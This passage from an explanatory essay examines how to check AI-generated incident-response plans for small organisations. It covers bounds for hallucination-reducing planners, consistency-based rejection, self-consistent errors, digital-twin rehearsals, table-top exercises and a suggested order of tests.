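e^(−2*ε*²*L*)

Suppose a specialist checks 100 actions and finds 20 wrong. With *ε* = 0.15, the formula gives about 1%, so we can be 99% confident that *h* is below 35%. The chance that three proposed actions are all wrong is then at most 0.35³, or about 4%, and the chance that five are all wrong is at most about 0.5%.

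The other way to fail is to choose a wrong action when a good one is available. The proof rules this out only if

*δ* > 2*ηJ*(*J̃* + 1)

where *δ* is the least time that a useful action saves, *η* is the total error in the model's predicted probabilities, and *J* and *J̃* are the longest true and predicted recovery times. This is a very strict condition. If both recovery times are 13 actions and a useful action saves at least one, *η* must be below 1/364. The model's probabilities for what happens next could then be off by less than 0.3 percentage points in total.

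The method may still work when the condition fails, but the bound no longer applies. An earlier version of *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* reports that the conditions did not fully hold in the experiments. The measured error rate stayed below the bound, but it fell roughly linearly rather than exponentially as the number of proposed actions grew.

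### Rejecting inconsistent answers

The consistency method, from *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, can also decline to choose. The model again proposes three actions and predicts how much time the recovery would still take after each. The method then calculates a consistency score:

*λ* = exp[−(*β*/*N*) Σ(*Tᵢ* − *T̄*)²]

Here *Tᵢ* is the predicted remaining time after action *i*, *T̄* is the average prediction, *N* is the number of actions, and *β* is 0.9. If the score is above 0.9, the method picks the action with the shortest predicted time. Otherwise it tests the best candidate on a copy of the system or asks an expert, adds the feedback to the prompt, and tries again.

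| Predicted remaining actions | Consistency | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1.00 | Accept |
| 10, 10, 11 | 0.82 | Reject |
| 10, 11, 12 | 0.55 | Reject |
| 5, 60, 120 | about 0 | Reject |

If the predictions are whole numbers, the method accepts an action only when all three predictions are identical. The score compares the predictions, not the actions, so three very different actions can still count as consistent.

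The researchers set the threshold at 0.9 using 100 examples in which the chosen action was known to be wrong, so that a wrong action would pass at most 5% of the time. The 5% limit assumes that the examples are independent and that future wrong actions resemble them, which may not hold for a new kind of attack or unusual software. It also applies only to a single attempt. If the model keeps proposing wrong actions, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 15% after three attempts.

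The share of accepted actions that are wrong can also differ from the 5%, because it depends on how good the model is. Suppose the method accepts 60% of correct actions and 5% of wrong ones. If 20 out of 100 of the model's actions are wrong, the method accepts 48 correct actions and one wrong one, so about 2% of the accepted actions are wrong. If 80 out of 100 are wrong, it accepts 12 correct actions and four wrong ones, so 25% of the accepted actions are wrong.

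In the experiments, the wrong-action rate was 2% with the rejection step and 6% without it. The method made 2.2 requests for feedback on average, and about half were unnecessary. The feedback was a written explanation of why an action would or would not work. An office manager would need an expert or a realistic copy of the system to get the same help.

### Shorter recoveries

The researchers tested both methods on 25 incidents from public datasets, against three leading models of 2025:

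| Method or model | Average recovery time |
|---|---|
| Consistency method | 12.02 |
| Simulation method | 13.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.09 |
| o3 | 17.28 |

The papers report cuts of up to 22% for the simulation method and up to 30% for the consistency method, which match the comparison with o3. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the three models, the cuts are 17% and 26%. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) reports a similar cut of 23% for another planner that simulates results before acting.

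"Recovery time" here counts actions, with a penalty for unnecessary steps, so a shorter recovery might not take fewer hours. The small model was also specially trained on response plans, while the larger ones were not. But training doesn't explain the whole advantage, because without simulation the small model's average recovery time rose to 20.87, worse than that of any of the larger models.

The simulation method did less to prevent complete failures. It failed to recover the system in 3.0% of cases, compared with 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. About 8% of the method's actions were still ineffective, compared with 11% of Gemini's.

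### Why consistent answers can all be wrong

Generating a plan repeatedly reveals errors that vary between attempts. If the model has no information about how long the firm keeps its logs, it might write 30 days in one plan and 90 in another. But all its plans may leave out active sessions, because most of the procedures it learned from do. Asking the model to predict the results won't help if it wrongly predicts that a password reset locks the intruder out. Step 4 might not count as wrong under the definition in the two papers, since resetting the passwords does make some progress.

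*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses the term *self-consistent errors* for wrong answers that a model repeats across attempts. Errors that vary between attempts become much rarer as models get larger, but self-consistent errors stay about as common or even increase. All four types of detection method in the study had trouble finding them. As models improve, repeated generation may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

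Such errors also weaken the guarantee from proposing several actions. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time overall. If its attempts are independent, three attempts are all wrong 0.8% of the time. But if half of its errors come from situations in which it is always wrong, all three are wrong about 10% of the time, and further attempts hardly help.

The same study found that self-consistent errors often differ between models, so it makes sense to use a different model for one of the attempts. The benefit may be modest, because models from different developers share many errors too.

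Generating the server plan repeatedly would probably work best for checking the retention period in step 5. It might also reveal the problem with the restart in step 2 if some versions copy the memory first. It would be less useful for the backup, the missing sessions and the old menu name, since a model could easily repeat all three errors.

### Rehearsal on a copy

A *digital twin* is an isolated copy of a system used for testing. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) describes how to make one for a cloud system by taking snapshots of its parts and running them in a private cloud. An AI agent can then test recovery actions on the copy before anyone applies them to the real system. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) uses a copy to test both the recovery actions and the exact commands.

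Rehearsing the server plan would expose the missing menu item straight away. The other errors would show up only if someone planned what to look for:

- To test step 2, start a harmless program with an unusual name before the rehearsal, then have someone look for it in the memory copy. After a restart, it won't be there.
- To test step 3, put a harmless marker file on the copy and make a backup. If the file is still there after the restore, an intruder's program could have survived in the same way.
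- To test step 4, use a test account for the second-device check.

As with the rules, someone has to know about each problem to design a test for it. Without these tests, a trial run in which somebody just follows the seven steps could easily end with a working server and four undetected errors.

Step 5 is hard to test this way because a rehearsal lasts a few hours and the logs expire after weeks. Looking up how long the logs are kept is quicker. A small firm also can't copy its email provider's systems, so it would have to use test accounts. If it copies the server after a break-in, the copy may contain the intruder's program and must stay off the network.

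### Table-top exercises and user trials

NIST's *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (2006), the US government's guidance on such exercises, describes two main types. In a *table-top exercise*, the people who would respond to an incident talk through an invented one. In a *functional exercise*, they carry out their duties in a simulated setting. According to NIST, these exercises are meant to train staff, try out plans and test systems. Training and testing can conflict, because staff who practise a wrong step may get better at doing the wrong thing.

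A table-top exercise is useful for finding gaps in staffing and information. Someone may discover that only one employee can sign in to the backup service, or that the plan gives no phone number for the email provider. The exercise can also reveal contradictions if the scenario includes specific dates. If the staff were told that the intruder first signed in 21 days ago, they would have to work out which logs will expire first, and would be more likely to notice the conflict between 30 and 90 days. But if nobody in the room knows that active sessions can continue after a password change, they will all wrongly agree that the new passwords have locked the intruder out.

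In a user trial, someone who has not seen the plan follows it on a practice system while another person watches without helping. This can reveal correct steps that the reader can't carry out. The office manager may not know how to save a copy of a server's memory or find which accounts the intruder used. Playbooks seem to have this problem too. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* criticizes their generic steps, citing a 2022 usability study by Stevens and colleagues.

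A few trials are enough to find common obstacles. If a step stops 30% of readers, the chance that it stops at least one of five readers is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If it stops only 10% of readers, the chance is 41%.

Users can follow a step without difficulty even though it is wrong, as with much of the harmful security chatbot's advice. For example, "Restore the server from the most recent backup" would probably go smoothly in every trial, even when it is the wrong step. There appear to be no published figures on how many wrong steps user trials or table-top exercises find in security plans.

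Some harm appears only in a real incident. An intruder may notice the response and delete the backups, staff may be tired, customers may be calling, and someone may need the evidence later for an insurance claim. A practice system lacks these conditions, which may be the ones that matter most, so a clean trial shows only that the steps work without them.

### An order of tests for a small organisation

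No published study appears to have compared sequences of tests. The order below starts with the tests that require the least effort and ends with the trials, because each correction to the plan makes earlier trials less informative.

1. Mark every step that nobody could undo, such as a restart, a restore or a deletion. Get a specialist's approval before carrying out any of these.
2. Apply a one-page list of rules that a specialist has written in advance. With the rules suggested above, this could catch all the errors in the server plan, though the menu name also has to go through step 5 of this list.
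3. Write down every date, time limit and system name in the plan and compare them. This catches the conflict between 30 and 90 days even if no rule covers it.
4. Give the same facts to the AI in a new conversation, and to a model from another company. Treat every important difference as a question to resolve, but don't treat agreement as approval.
5. Open each menu that the plan mentions, without changing anything, and check that the setting exists.
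6. Hold a table-top exercise with exact dates and at least one person who is unavailable.
7. Correct the plan, then ask a colleague who hasn't read it to follow the reversible steps on a spare machine and a test account. Include the second-device check.

During a real break-in, the office manager may have time for only the first three tests and should call for help before starting them. The manager can unplug the network cable before running any tests, because this limits the damage and is easy to reverse.

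Without a specialist's rules, the firm could write its own from CISA's advice. These would probably catch the restart, the unchecked backup and the delayed log export, but not the missing instruction about sessions. If the firm can afford only a few hours of a specialist's time, I think they are better spent writing the rules than reviewing one plan, because the rules also apply to later plans.

The firm would still need a specialist during the incident. A rule can require the office manager to use a clean backup, but it can't identify which backup is clean. If two versions of the plan differ on an irreversible step, the office manager also needs someone who can determine which is right, or whether both are wrong.
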